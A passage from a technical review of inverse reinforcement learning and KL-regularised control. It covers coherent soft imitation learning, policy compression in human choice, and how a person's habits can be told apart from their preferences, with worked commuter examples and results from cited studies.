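When distillation worked, it made good answers more frequent without making new ones possible. In a different pairing, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%, but the untrained student could solve every problem the trained one could if given enough attempts.

### Coherent soft imitation learning

*Coherent soft imitation learning* keeps a uniform prior p and applies the inversion formula to a cloned policy. Watson and colleagues first train a policy π to predict the demonstrator's actions (behavioural cloning). They then use λ log(π/p) as a fixed reward and, starting from π, improve the policy by reinforcement learning at a lower temperature. They call the reward "coherent" because the cloned policy is already optimal for it. Methods that learn the reward and the policy together tend to unlearn the cloned behaviour at the start of training.

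The gain comes from situations the demonstrator never reached. A cloned driver who drifts off the road may not know what to do, because the demonstrator stayed on it. If there are two actions and the clone gives the demonstrated one a probability of 90%, that action has a reward of log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 and the other has log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61. If the clone falls back to 50/50 in unfamiliar states, every action there has a reward of zero, so the agent gets more reward by returning to familiar states and doing what the demonstrator did.

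If the clone does not fall back to the prior, this incentive can reverse. Neural networks often extrapolate confidently and may give one action 99% probability in a state they have never seen. The reward for that action would be log(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.68, more than the reward for the demonstrated action, so the agent would learn to seek out unfamiliar states. For continuous actions, the usual networks tend to collapse to the limits of the action range. Watson and colleagues therefore use a wide final layer with a periodic activation function, which makes the policy return approximately to the prior away from the data.

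On a small grid with one goal and one forbidden square, the cloned policy matched the expert's score of 1.237. With a random wind added, the expert scored 0.052, the coherent method 0.044 and the clone 0.002. On simulated robot-hand tasks, the coherent method matched or beat cloning, but it seemed unable to do tasks that a clone trained on many demonstrations could not do.

The constant in the reward matters when a task ends on success. If most rewards are positive, the agent earns more by never finishing. The method subtracts an upper bound from the reward so that it is always negative, which gives the agent a reason to finish.

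Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, applied the method to pi-0.5, a large robot-control model. Training its billions of parameters by trial and error takes a lot of compute, so they froze pi-0.5 and trained a small second policy. At each step, the robot executes the average of the two policies' actions. Training the small policy to correct pi-0.5 worked less well, because a policy cloned from corrections learns the large model's errors, and the resulting reward separated expert actions from others less clearly.

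The method reached a success rate of at least 90% on five of six simulated tasks. On Threading, which requires a precise insertion, success rose from 14% to 92%. The method made no significant progress on Nut Assembly, the longest and hardest task, but it was the only one that did not make pi-0.5 worse there. A rival method did better on one of the other tasks.

The researchers also trained a version with the same small policy and demonstrations but a reward only for success. They measured how far each method fell short of perfect performance during training, on a scale from 0 for a policy that always succeeds to 5 for one that never does. On Threading, the coherent method scored 1.04 and the success-only version scored 4.83. The success-only version was also not regularised towards the cloned policy, so the difference is not due to the reward alone.

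In the one real-world test, a robot arm had to push a cube over a finish line without leaving a marked track. It succeeded almost every time after about 28 minutes of interaction. Giving pi-0.5 the same amount of extra human demonstration instead brought its success rate to only about 50%.

The uniform prior is enough here because imitation requires only the sum r + λ log p. An agent that maximises this sum with a uniform prior at the same temperature behaves exactly as the demonstrator did, whatever the demonstrator's default was. During later training, Watson and colleagues instead penalise departures from the cloned policy, because training with a uniform prior became unstable.

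Lowering the temperature then strengthens whatever the demonstrator did most often, including habits. When people show a robot how to do a task, their most frequent movements are mostly good ones. But Scherer and colleagues warn that the method also reinforces demonstrators' flaws, such as hesitation.

### Improving behaviour or describing wants

A reward of zero has a different meaning under each of these priors:

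| Source of the prior | What a reward of zero everywhere means |
|---|---|
| Passive dynamics | The body moves as it would with no muscles or motors at work |
| Baseline policy | The demonstrator acts like the baseline |
| Default from other tasks | The agent acts as it does on average over its goals |
| Model before tuning | Tuning changed nothing |
| Uniform | The demonstrator chooses every action equally often |

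Under any of these conditions, the demonstrator may still care what happens. Suppose a language model insults users in one response in a thousand, both before and after tuning. The log-ratio gives insults no penalty, although the developers may care about them a great deal. This is harmless while the starting model remains the prior, because the prior keeps insults rare. But if someone transfers the reward to another model, as Feng and colleagues do, and that model insults users in one response in ten, the reward does nothing to lower that rate.

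The tests in these papers could not detect such a gap. They count correct answers, caught balls and completed assemblies, so they show whether a reward improves performance on a task the researchers chose. The commuter with the tunnel habit has no such score. A coherent imitator with a uniform prior would copy the habit and, at a lower temperature, strengthen it, although the commuter prefers the bridge. To recover that preference, an analyst needs the commuter's own default, but can't compute it from physics or look it up in an earlier version of the commuter.

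## What experiments show about people's default behaviour

Nobody can look up the commuter's default, but experiments can show whether people's defaults are usually flat. Bobu and colleagues found that people do not choose evenly among routes when some are similar to each other. In other experiments, people who choose repeatedly from a short list of distinct options lean towards whatever they usually do.

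### Leaning towards one's own average

Theories of *policy compression* start from limited memory. A person who acts differently in every situation has to remember which action goes with which situation, while a person who does the same thing everywhere has almost nothing to remember. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure this burden as *policy complexity*, the average KL divergence between a person's choices in each state and the same person's choices overall:

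Σ_s P(s) KL(π(·|s)‖P), with P(a) = Σ_s P(s) π(a|s),

where P(s) is how often state s comes up. Someone who maximises reward minus λ times this complexity behaves like a KL-control agent whose prior is P. No other prior makes the penalty smaller, because the average divergence from any prior p equals the policy complexity plus KL(P‖p). The best default for a person with limited memory is therefore the person's own average behaviour, which is flat only if the person uses every action equally often.

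Suppose the tunnel is better than the bridge by 2 on four days in five, the bridge is better by 2 on the fifth, and λ = 1. With a flat default, the commuter takes the better route 88% of the time on both kinds of day. With the best default, the commuter takes the tunnel on 98% of the days that favour it and 53% of the days that favour the bridge, or 89% of all days. An analyst who assumed a flat prior would conclude from these choices that the tunnel is slightly better even on days that favour the bridge. If the differences were 1 instead of 2, the best plan would be to take the tunnel every day, because telling the days apart would not be worth the effort.

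Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people recruited online. On each trial, a person saw one of three pictures and pressed one of three keys, learning by trial and error which keys earned a reward. Each of three tasks compared two conditions. The table gives the size of the predicted lean as Cohen's d, the average effect divided by its standard deviation across people. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

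| What differed between the conditions | Predicted lean | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| One picture appeared three times as often as each of the others | Towards that picture's best key when answering the other two pictures wrongly | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| One key always paid off for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second key that always paid off | Towards the shared key for those two pictures | 0.31 and 0.34 |
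| People had one second to answer instead of two | Towards the key that was best for two of the pictures when answering the third wrongly | 0.32 |

The second task is the most direct test of a flat default. Both keys earned a reward every time, so a maximum-entropy agent would press them equally often. People preferred the shared key, but they showed no such preference in the control condition, where no key was better overall. In the third task, if people had a flat default and time pressure raised the temperature, they would make more errors of every kind. But errors increased only for the third picture, where the usual key was wrong.

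The lean was also stronger in people with less complex policies. The correlation was −0.82 in the second task but only −0.18 in the first, and part of it arises because Lai and Gershman computed both quantities from the same choices. People's policy complexity in one task correlated moderately with their complexity in another (0.43 to 0.57), so the penalty for leaving the default may partly be a stable personal trait. In data from an earlier experiment with 40 people, the lean appeared however many pictures people had to remember, and it grew slightly but unsteadily with the number of pictures. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* extends the theory to large sets of actions, where people can simplify further by considering only some of them.

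These results are stronger evidence against a flat default than for limited memory as the explanation. The two rival models that Lai and Gershman tested learn each picture separately and have no tendency to repeat a key. Someone who sees a key work for two pictures and guesses that it works for the third would show a similar lean. So would someone who returns to a familiar key out of motor habit, which Lai and Gershman acknowledge may have contributed. Most people also earned less than the theoretical maximum for their level of complexity.

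### Repetition, habit and memory

Psychologists call the tendency to repeat past choices regardless of reward *perseveration*. *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity* (Gershman, 2020) derives it from that trade-off. The optimal choice probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ + log P(a)), where P(a) is the past frequency of action a, so log P(a) should have a weight of exactly 1. Gershman estimated this weight for 91 people in a learning task and 1,000 players of an online task-switching game. The estimate was between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of the first group and 96% of the second.

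That is a striking match for a number that the theory fixes in advance. However, P(a) was estimated from each person's last five choices, so a simple habit model, in which each use of an action strengthens it, would produce the same kind of bias without any optimisation. The model comparison did not include a habit model and tested only whether the weight had to vary between people or could stay at 1.

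*Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* distinguishes perseveration from habit, which tends to depend more on the situation, past rewards and time. People can also alternate rhythmically between actions, the opposite of perseverating. A default that consists only of average frequencies can't represent alternation. A driver who takes the bridge and the tunnel on alternate days takes each half the time, but each day's choice is completely predictable from the previous one.

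It is also unclear whether perseveration is the best use of limited resources. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, researchers fitted a model to mouse behaviour and then varied its tendency to repeat choices. The simulated mice earned the most reward at roughly the level of repetition that real mice show. But when the researchers gave reward more weight and slowed the reward learning, the simulated mice earned even more, and repetition no longer helped. Perseveration may therefore compensate for poor learning. However, *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* (2025) applies the policy-compression formula to mice that report the position of a visual pattern, and links more complex choices to weaker dopamine responses. This suggests that complexity is more than a convenient summary of behaviour.

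### The default as effort

In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Payam Piray and Nathaniel Daw propose that the brain plans by solving something like the linear Bellman equation. It can then store one map of how states connect under the default behaviour and reuse that map whenever the goal changes. The KL penalty is a by-product of this shortcut, and Piray and Daw identify it with the effort of *cognitive control*, the ability to override an automatic response.

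The main example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells the name of a different colour. Reading is much more practised than naming ink colours, so suppose the default is to read the word 90% of the time. At λ = 1, a KL-control agent names the ink 69% of the time if the right answer is worth 3 more than the wrong one, and 94% of the time if it is worth 5 more. The model therefore explains why people make these errors and why offering money reduces them, an effect found in an earlier experiment with 20 people.

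The default can also affect behaviour when there is no reward to gain. In one experiment, rats learned that a signal predicts a particular food, and separately learned to press two levers, each for a different food. The signal then made them press the lever for the food it predicted, although it had no effect on what the levers delivered. The rats still did this after eating their fill of both foods. Piray and Daw explain that an agent with nothing to gain follows its default, and that the signal had shifted the rats' default.

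In a simulated building with four rooms, an agent practised reaching a goal 1,000 times while its default drifted slowly towards its own choices. This practice helped when the goal moved within the same room, but when the goal moved to another room, the agent tended to enter the old room first. A large enough reward overcomes this habit.

Piray and Daw tested no new participants, and they used a uniform default in most of their simulations. They note that the Stroop and rat results depend only on the KL penalty. Other theories also lead to this penalty, so the results don't show that the brain plans in the way they propose. Their model does make one distinctive prediction, which comes from the same optimism about chance that distorted the 2008 path formula. In their example, one action leads to a gamble between +10 and −10, and another leads somewhere better on average. The model chooses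 the gamble because its calculations treat the +10 as an outcome it can steer towards. They predict that people will either make this mistake or take longer to plan, and they knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

### Predicting people whose reward is known

Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, is more complicated than these small laboratory tasks. Since the score is the goal, researchers can test a model of behaviour without inferring the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, found that a maximum-entropy model predicted real players' next actions no better than random guessing in each of three kitchens.

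They blame the assumption that each choice is random independently of earlier ones. Real players made the same mistake repeatedly, and the softmax rule predicts that someone who makes a mistake is no more likely than before to make it again. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the softmax rule to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ μ(π) exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the average total reward of policy π and β corresponds to 1/λ. The weight μ(π) is a default over policies. Their version treats all actions alike but favours people who do nearly the same thing each time they are in the same state.

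Suppose this model is given that the bridge is better than the tunnel by 1, and that β = 1. With the level of consistency that Laidlaw and Dragan assumed, it initially gives the bridge a probability of 67%. After the commuter takes the tunnel on four mornings, it gives the tunnel a probability of 95%, while the softmax rule for single trips still gives the bridge 73%.

In Overcooked, the new model predicted players nearly as well as a model trained to imitate people in the same kitchen, even though it had only one game of less than three minutes to adapt to each player. An AI partner trained with the new model also cooperated better with a simulated human than one trained with the maximum-entropy model.

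Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known will not recover the right reward when it is unknown. This is a serious problem for the flat default, at least in this game, but their own model would not automatically solve it. If the model were not given the better route, four tunnel trips could reflect either a consistent habit or a preference for the tunnel. They left reward inference to future work.

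### How much does a wrong model distort the reward?

Testing reward inference on real people is difficult because researchers rarely know what the people want, and the answers people give when asked may be biased too. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people with known rewards and distorted planning. The eight distortions included short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over chance.

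When the analyst treated these simulated people as noisily rational, the estimate of the reward was sometimes less accurate than it had been before seeing any behaviour. A model with the right type of distortion but the wrong strength often did much better than the softmax rule.

A distortion in people's behaviour can even make their reward easier to infer, if it is modelled correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, identifying the right one with certainty would provide log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of information. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead provided 0.70 nats, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead provided 0.004. The far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever the reward, but the short-sighted driver behaved differently when speed mattered a lot.

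None of the eight distortions was a habit, but the same reasoning applies to habits. Suppose a commuter prefers the bridge to the tunnel by 4. With a flat default, the commuter takes the bridge on 98% of days, and the rare exceptions reveal little about the strength of the preference. With the 90/10 tunnel habit, the share falls to 86%, and an analyst who knows about the habit needs only about a seventh as many trips to estimate the preference equally precisely. If the analyst assumes a flat default instead, the estimate will be about 1.8 rather than 4, however many trips there are.

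Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the human model can cause only a small error in the reward. Let θ* be the true reward weights and θ̃ the analyst's estimate. Under two conditions, they prove that the average squared error satisfies

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D,

where D is the KL divergence of the person's real behaviour from the assumed model's prediction *at the true reward*, averaged over the states that the person visits.

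One condition is that the right human model would identify a single reward, which sets aside ambiguities such as shaping. The other is that the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, curves downwards by at least c everywhere, so it has only one peak. For example, if raising the value of the bridge makes someone more likely to take it, raising the value further must not make that person switch back. Some ordinary problems violate this condition, such as Hong and colleagues' small grid, in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

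When there is plenty of data, the assumed model fits worse at the true θ* than at the best estimate θ̃, by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². Its fit at θ* is D worse than a perfect model's. Since its fit at θ̃ can't be better than a perfect model's, the difference between the two fits is at most D. Therefore (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is at most D, which gives the bound.

For the commuter, c depends on how evenly the trips split. The table shows what happens when an analyst wrongly assumes a flat default:

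| Real preference for the bridge | Real default (bridge / tunnel) | Divergence D | Error in the inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% / 55% | 0.004 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 45% / 55% | 0.00015 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10% / 90% | 0.54 | 2.2 |

A mild habit causes a mild error, as the theorem implies. But for someone with a strong preference, the same error occurs at a far smaller divergence, because c shrinks when one option dominates. The last row is also consistent with the theorem, since the 90/10 habit is not a small error in the human model.

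An analyst also can't use the fit to the data to check that D is small, because D depends on the unknown true reward. The inferred reward fits the data perfectly in all three rows.

Hong and colleagues also prove a pessimistic result for continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model, yet whose real reward is very far from the inferred one. Under one particular reward, this person's probability density is unusually high in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. The person still rarely acts inside these intervals because they are so narrow, so the KL divergence stays small. But the recorded actions have their highest density under that reward, so it fits the record best.

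The two theorems are compatible because this person violates the curvature condition. The densities of the recorded actions jump at one reward instead of changing smoothly. The pessimistic theorem also lets an adversary tailor the person to one record, while the optimistic one averages over all the records the person might produce. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider the construction unlikely in practice. Still, their guarantee covers only the distance between rewards. They point out that a small error in the reward can cause a large loss of performance in some new environments, so no general bound on that loss is possible.

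In experiments by Hong and colleagues, reward errors shrank as the human model improved. One experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the analyst had to infer the pad's position. The researchers trained an imitator on the games of 10 people, who tended to crash early because they misjudged gravity. As they moved the assumed model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitator, the estimate of the pad's position became steadily more accurate.

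That test is easier than most real ones. Every intermediate model was a mixture of perfect play and the correct model, whereas a researcher improving a human model may add a bias that people do not have. The reward was also described by a single number, the position of the pad, so it could account for fewer kinds of habit than a reward with a separate value for each action.

### Fitting the default as a description

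In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) treat the default as something an analyst can estimate. They argue that knowing only a person's reward reveals little about how that person decides, for example whether a doctor is aggressive or flexible. In their framework, the analyst fixes some of a decision-maker's parameters, called normative, and fits the others, called descriptive. The reward, the prior and the temperature can each belong to either group.

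Their most general model has three penalties, each with its own weight. The first, which is the penalty in KL control, is for acting differently from a default policy. The second is for departing from default assumptions about how the world works, and the third is for departing from a default way of updating beliefs on new evidence. A doctor who keeps to a routine whatever the patient's condition would have a high weight on the first penalty. They classify maximum-entropy IRL as having only the first penalty.

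The fitted description depends on what the analyst fixes. Each row below reproduces the commuter's 23% of trips by the bridge exactly:

| What the analyst fixes | Default that fits (bridge / tunnel) |
|---|---|
| Bridge better by 1, λ = 0.5 | 4% / 96% |
| Bridge better by 1, λ = 1 | 10% / 90% |
| Bridge better by 1, λ = 2 | 15% / 85% |
| Routes equally good, any λ | 23% / 77% |
| Tunnel better by 1.2, λ = 1 | 50% / 50% |

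Policy compression would remove some of this freedom, because it ties the default to the person's average behaviour across situations. In the example with good days for each route, an analyst who uses that average as the prior recovers the difference of 2 on both kinds of day. But this works only if the analyst has choices from several situations and policy compression is right about where defaults come from.

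Jarrett and colleagues want to describe decision-makers relative to an ideal, and in medicine a guideline can sometimes supply one. The fitted default then shows how a doctor's routine departs from the guideline. Someone trying to learn what the commuter wants has no such ideal and needs evidence about the default that doesn't already assume the reward.

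## Telling a person's reward apart from their habits

An analyst can get some of that evidence by watching the commuter under different conditions, but not by watching for longer on the same roads. Changing the roads removes the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, but separating the commuter's reward from the habit requires changing how much the choice matters or how carefully the commuter makes it.

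### The same reward in two environments

A single record of behaviour leaves one free number for each state, the soft value V(s). Cao and colleagues determine these numbers by observing the same reward under two sets of conditions. Suppose the policy is π₁ under discount γ₁ and one set of transitions, and π₂ under γ₂ and another. With a flat prior, the inversion formula gives the reward twice:

r(s, a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s′)]

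r(s, a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[V₂(s′)].

With n states and k actions, subtracting one line from the other eliminates r and leaves nk linear equations in the 2n unknown values. If the actions have sufficiently different effects under the two conditions, the equations determine the values up to a constant, and substituting V₁ into the first line gives the reward.

The airport driver, for example, waited on 38% of days when one wait in ten led to a long trip, and on 82% of days when one in two did. Let x be the value of the long trip and y the value of the immediate fare, both compared with getting nothing. The log-odds of waiting are −0.5 and 1.5, so 0.1x − y = −0.5 and 0.5x − y = 1.5. Solving these gives x = 5 and y = 1, the driver's real rewards.

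The two conditions have to differ a lot, because a small difference between them magnifies errors in the data. With 400 days of records at each set of odds, the estimate of x has a standard error of about 0.4. If the odds had improved only from 10% to 12%, the standard error would be about 7, which is more than the value of the trip.

Observing a person under a deadline can replace observing them in a second environment. People often choose differently as time runs out, and Cao and colleagues prove that these changes can determine a reward that stays the same over time, again up to a constant. In a deterministic environment, this works if the person can stay in the starting state, can reach every state, and has at least one more step than the farthest state requires. The analyst also has to know the reward for the final state.

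*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that an analyst can run before collecting any behaviour, because it depends only on the transitions and the discounts. The test uses the matrix of coefficients of the unknown values, which has 2n columns. Two demonstrators who share a reward determine it up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, so that the equations leave only one number free. If the two differ only in their discounts, the test is equivalent to the condition for recovering a state-only reward from one demonstrator. The commute fails that condition, so comparing a patient commuter with an impatient one on the same roads would not determine the rewards.

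They also prove that no number of demonstrators determines the reward if it can depend on something that changes by itself, such as the weather. For example, adding 10 to every reward on rainy days changes no driver's choices, because no turn affects the rain. This ambiguity doesn't affect route predictions, but it matters to someone using the reward to decide whether the driver would like to move to a drier city.

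Even the one remaining constant can matter. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel-choice research, notes that a constant shift is harmless only when trip length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

### The habit stays in the answer

Now suppose that the demonstrator has a default p(a|s) that the analyst doesn't know and that is the same under both conditions. The inversion formula then contains λ log(π/p) instead of λ log π. Moving the default to the left side gives

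r(s, a) + λ log p(a|s) = λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s′)],

and the same left side for the second condition. The right sides are exactly what they were with a flat prior. An analyst who subtracts one from the other removes the habit along with the reward, solves for the correct soft values, and then recovers r + λ log p. Further environments add equations, but every one of them has the same left side.

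Suppose the airport driver waits nine days in ten by default. The habit adds 2.2 to both log-odds, so the driver waits on 85% of days at the poor odds and 98% at the better ones. The analyst still finds x = 5, because the habit cancels in the difference between the two log-odds. But y comes out as −1.2 instead of 1, as if the driver would rather go home empty than take the fare. The habit distorts only the rewards of options that the driver chooses between. A driver who waits gets the long trip only by chance, so its value comes out right.

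It is therefore useful to look for rewards attached to outcomes that a person influences but does not choose directly. Separating reward from habit this way also requires the habit to stay the same, which is doubtful when the demonstrators are different people or one person in two cities. Suppose the driver has the waiting habit at the first airport but not at the second, and so waits on 85% of days at the first and 82% at the second. An analyst who assumes the habit is the same at both solves 0.4x = −0.2 and concludes that the driver slightly dislikes long trips.

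With many states and actions there are more equations than unknowns, so if the habit has changed, the equations will often have no solution. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, a reward consistent with both records either doesn't exist or is determined up to a constant. Finding no solution shows the analyst that something in the model is wrong, but not what.

Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward that fits two demonstrators leads to the right behaviour in a third environment, even if the reward stays ambiguous. If the habit is stable, the result also holds for r + λ log p, so an agent trained on that reward would behave as the person would, including their habit.

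### Raising the stakes

A habit adds the same amount to the log-odds however much the choice matters, while a preference counts for more when more is at stake. Suppose we can multiply all the rewards by a known factor k without changing λ or the default. For the bridge and the tunnel, the log-odds of taking the bridge are then

k (r_bridge − r_tunnel)/λ + log(p_bridge/p_tunnel).

Plotting this against k gives a straight line whose slope is the preference divided by λ and whose intercept is the habit.

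Three commuters who are identical at the usual stakes show how the method works:

| Commuter | Bridge trips at k = 1 | At k = 2 | At k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bridge by 1, takes the tunnel nine days in ten by default | 23% | 45% | 69% |
| Prefers the tunnel by 1.2, has no habit | 23% | 8% | 3% |
| Has no preference, takes the tunnel on 77% of days by default | 23% | 23% | 23% |

For the commuter in the top row, the log-odds are −1.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 3, so the slope is 1 and the intercept is −2.2. That intercept corresponds to a 90/10 tunnel habit. In this case, 100 mornings at each of the two stakes are enough to give a 95% interval for the preference of about 0.7 to 1.3.

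Varying a toll or bonus does not separate a person's preference from their habit. Charging an extra euro to use the tunnel adds a known amount to the difference between the routes and leaves the rest unchanged. By varying the toll, an analyst learns how many euros one unit of λ is worth, but the intercept still combines preference and habit. This is why, in the example about minutes saved, fitting the model with a constant gave the value of time but did not explain the constant.

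One way to scale all the reward differences at once is to follow the person's choice only some of the time. Suppose a self-driving taxi asks a passenger to choose between two routes, follows the choice with probability q, and otherwise tosses a fair coin to pick the route. The difference in average reward between the two choices is then q times the difference in reward between the two routes. Raising q from one third to one triples the difference between the choices without changing the routes. This assumes that the passenger believes the stated odds and cares about average reward.

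The design also separates two kinds of habit that look the same in the KL formula. Unease on an unfamiliar road occurs during the ride, so it scales with q and counts as part of the reward. The tendency to press a familiar button acts at the moment of choosing, whether or not the taxi follows the choice, so it is part of the intercept.

Scaling the stakes doesn't remove the shaping ambiguity, so longer problems require varying both the stakes and the environment. Records from two sufficiently different environments at stake 1 determine r + λ log p up to a constant, and records from the same environments at stake 3 determine 3r + λ log p up to a constant. Half the difference is r, again up to a constant. Subtracting r from the first result leaves λ log p, whose constant is fixed because the default probabilities must add up to 1. In principle, then, four sets of records and a known λ determine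 both the reward and the habit.

### Changing how carefully people choose

Varying λ works in a similar way, and an analyst can learn something even without knowing its values. Suppose a person chooses among a bridge worth 2, a tunnel worth 1 and a ferry worth 0, with defaults of 10%, 80% and 10%. We watch the person choose in a hurry, at λ = 2, and then with time to think, at λ = 1:

| Route | Share in a hurry | Share with time to think | Change in the log of the share |
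|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 16.1% | 24.5% | +0.42 |
| Tunnel | 78.0% | 72.2% | −0.08 |
| Ferry | 5.9% | 3.3% | −0.58 |

The tunnel is the most popular route under both conditions, but the last column gives the true order of preference because the habit cancels out. It also gives the right relative spacing, since the gap between the bridge and the tunnel and the gap between the tunnel and the ferry are both 0.5. The analyst only has to know which condition made the person more careful, since swapping the two would reverse the order. The scale of the reward stays unknown, so with only two options the method shows which is better but not by how much.

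Lai and Gershman found that participants made more errors towards their usual key when rushed, which suggests that λ responds to such changes. But time pressure may also shorten the list of options people consider. If someone in a hurry forgets that there is a ferry, they will choose it more often when they have time to think, and the analyst will overestimate its reward.

### When the default moves with the stakes

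Both designs fail if the default changes with the conditions. Under policy compression it does, because the default is the person's average behaviour, which depends on how much is at stake.

Suppose the tunnel is better for the commuter by 2 on four days in five, and the bridge is better by 2 on the fifth. At the usual stakes, the best default is to take the tunnel 89% of the time. If we double the stakes for long enough that the commuter adapts, the best default falls to 81%. On the days that favour the bridge, the commuter's share of bridge trips rises from 47% to 93%. An analyst who fits a straight line to the log-odds against the stakes would estimate a preference of 2.7 for the bridge on those days and 1.3 for the tunnel on the others.

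That error preserves the direction of each preference, but other kinds of adaptation can reverse it. Suppose a commuter is more cautious when the trip matters more, so that the tunnel's default share rises from 90% at stake 1 to 99% at stake 3. The commuter still prefers the bridge by 1 but takes it on 17% of days at stake 3, down from 23% at stake 1. The fitted line slopes downwards, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the commuter prefers the tunnel by 0.2.

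Randomly mixing high and low stakes from day to day should help, because policy compression then implies a single default, averaged over all the days, and the line is straight again with the correct slope. This doesn't help with a commuter whose habits depend on cues, since announcing high stakes is itself a cue.

A third stake partly checks whether the default is stable. For the commuter who adapts by policy compression, the log-odds on bridge days rise by 2.7 from stake 1 to stake 2 but only by 2.1 from stake 2 to stake 3, so the points don't lie on a line. But if the log-odds of the default change in proportion to the stakes, the points do lie on a line, and adding more stakes won't reveal the error. The designs therefore still assume a stable default, which is a weaker assumption than a flat one, but choices alone cannot fully confirm it.

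### Why simplicity does not decide

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the common method of choosing the simplest explanation that fits isn't enough to tell a person's reward apart from their habits. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits. An observer who knows the whole policy has to work out which planner and reward produced it.

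Without assumptions about the planner, any reward fits the observed policy, because some planner would produce that policy from it. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can specify what they do in each one. Mindermann and Armstrong add, using a result about corrupted rewards, that for any policy an assistant follows, there is some reward under which the policy's loss is at least half the largest possible.

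They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. A few extra lines of code turn that program into a pair that fits but explains nothing, so such pairs are within a few lines of the shortest possible. One has a reward of zero and a planner that always follows the observed policy. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the best immediate reward.

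By the same argument, if a planner and a reward fit a person's behavior, so does the opposite reward with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two minus signs add very little code, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person who likes something from one who hates it and always fails to avoid it.

All of these have counterparts in KL control. The table shows four readings of a commuter who takes the bridge on 23% of days at stake 1 and 69% at stake 3. Each reproduces the record exactly:

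| Inferred reward | Default (bridge / tunnel) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge better by 1, multiplied by the stake | 10% / 90% | 1 |
| Both routes equally good | 23% / 77% at stake 1, 69% / 31% at stake 3 | any |
| Tunnel better by 1.2 at stake 1, bridge better by 0.8 at stake 3 | 50% / 50% | 1 |
| Tunnel better by 1, multiplied by the stake | 10% / 90% | −1 |

In the second row, all behaviour comes from habit. In the third, it all comes from reward, which is set using the logarithms of the observed probabilities. The commuter in the last row has a negative temperature and so is drawn towards options with lower reward.

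One objection to the simplicity argument is that the shortest description of human behaviour may include people's real wants and biases. The empty pairs would then have to contain the real pair plus the code that turns it into a policy, so the real pair would be simpler. This would require the brain's workings to divide into wants and errors in a way people would endorse. Mindermann and Armstrong doubt that they do, because people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even with the order of the questions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that any division people would endorse is considerably more complex than the shortest one, and the reversed pair is a problem whether or not they are right.

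Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people constantly attribute preferences and mistakes to each other, and often agree, so people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few modest ones would be enough to tell a person's reward apart from their habits. In the commuter's case, three assumptions rule out every row of the table except the top one: λ is positive, the default does not change with the stakes, and the reward scales as announced. Each is much weaker than assuming a flat default.

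Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. One model assumes that Alice is rational apart from softmax noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. Once Alice finishes it, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A second model also allows for Alice giving too much weight to the present, as many people do, and it never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

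Predictive accuracy alone would not be a reliable way to choose between such models. In another of their examples, someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets some of the details wrong could easily do worse.

### How wrong the model of the demonstrator can be

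An analyst might ignore the habit and simply use the maximum-entropy model. Skalse and Abate work out which departures from that model are harmless, meaning that the recovered reward ranks all policies in the same order as the real one, whatever the real reward is. They prove that the only harmless departure from the causal-entropy model is a wrong temperature, which can differ from one reward to another. The same is true of the Boltzmann model, while no departure from the model of a perfectly rational demonstrator is harmless.

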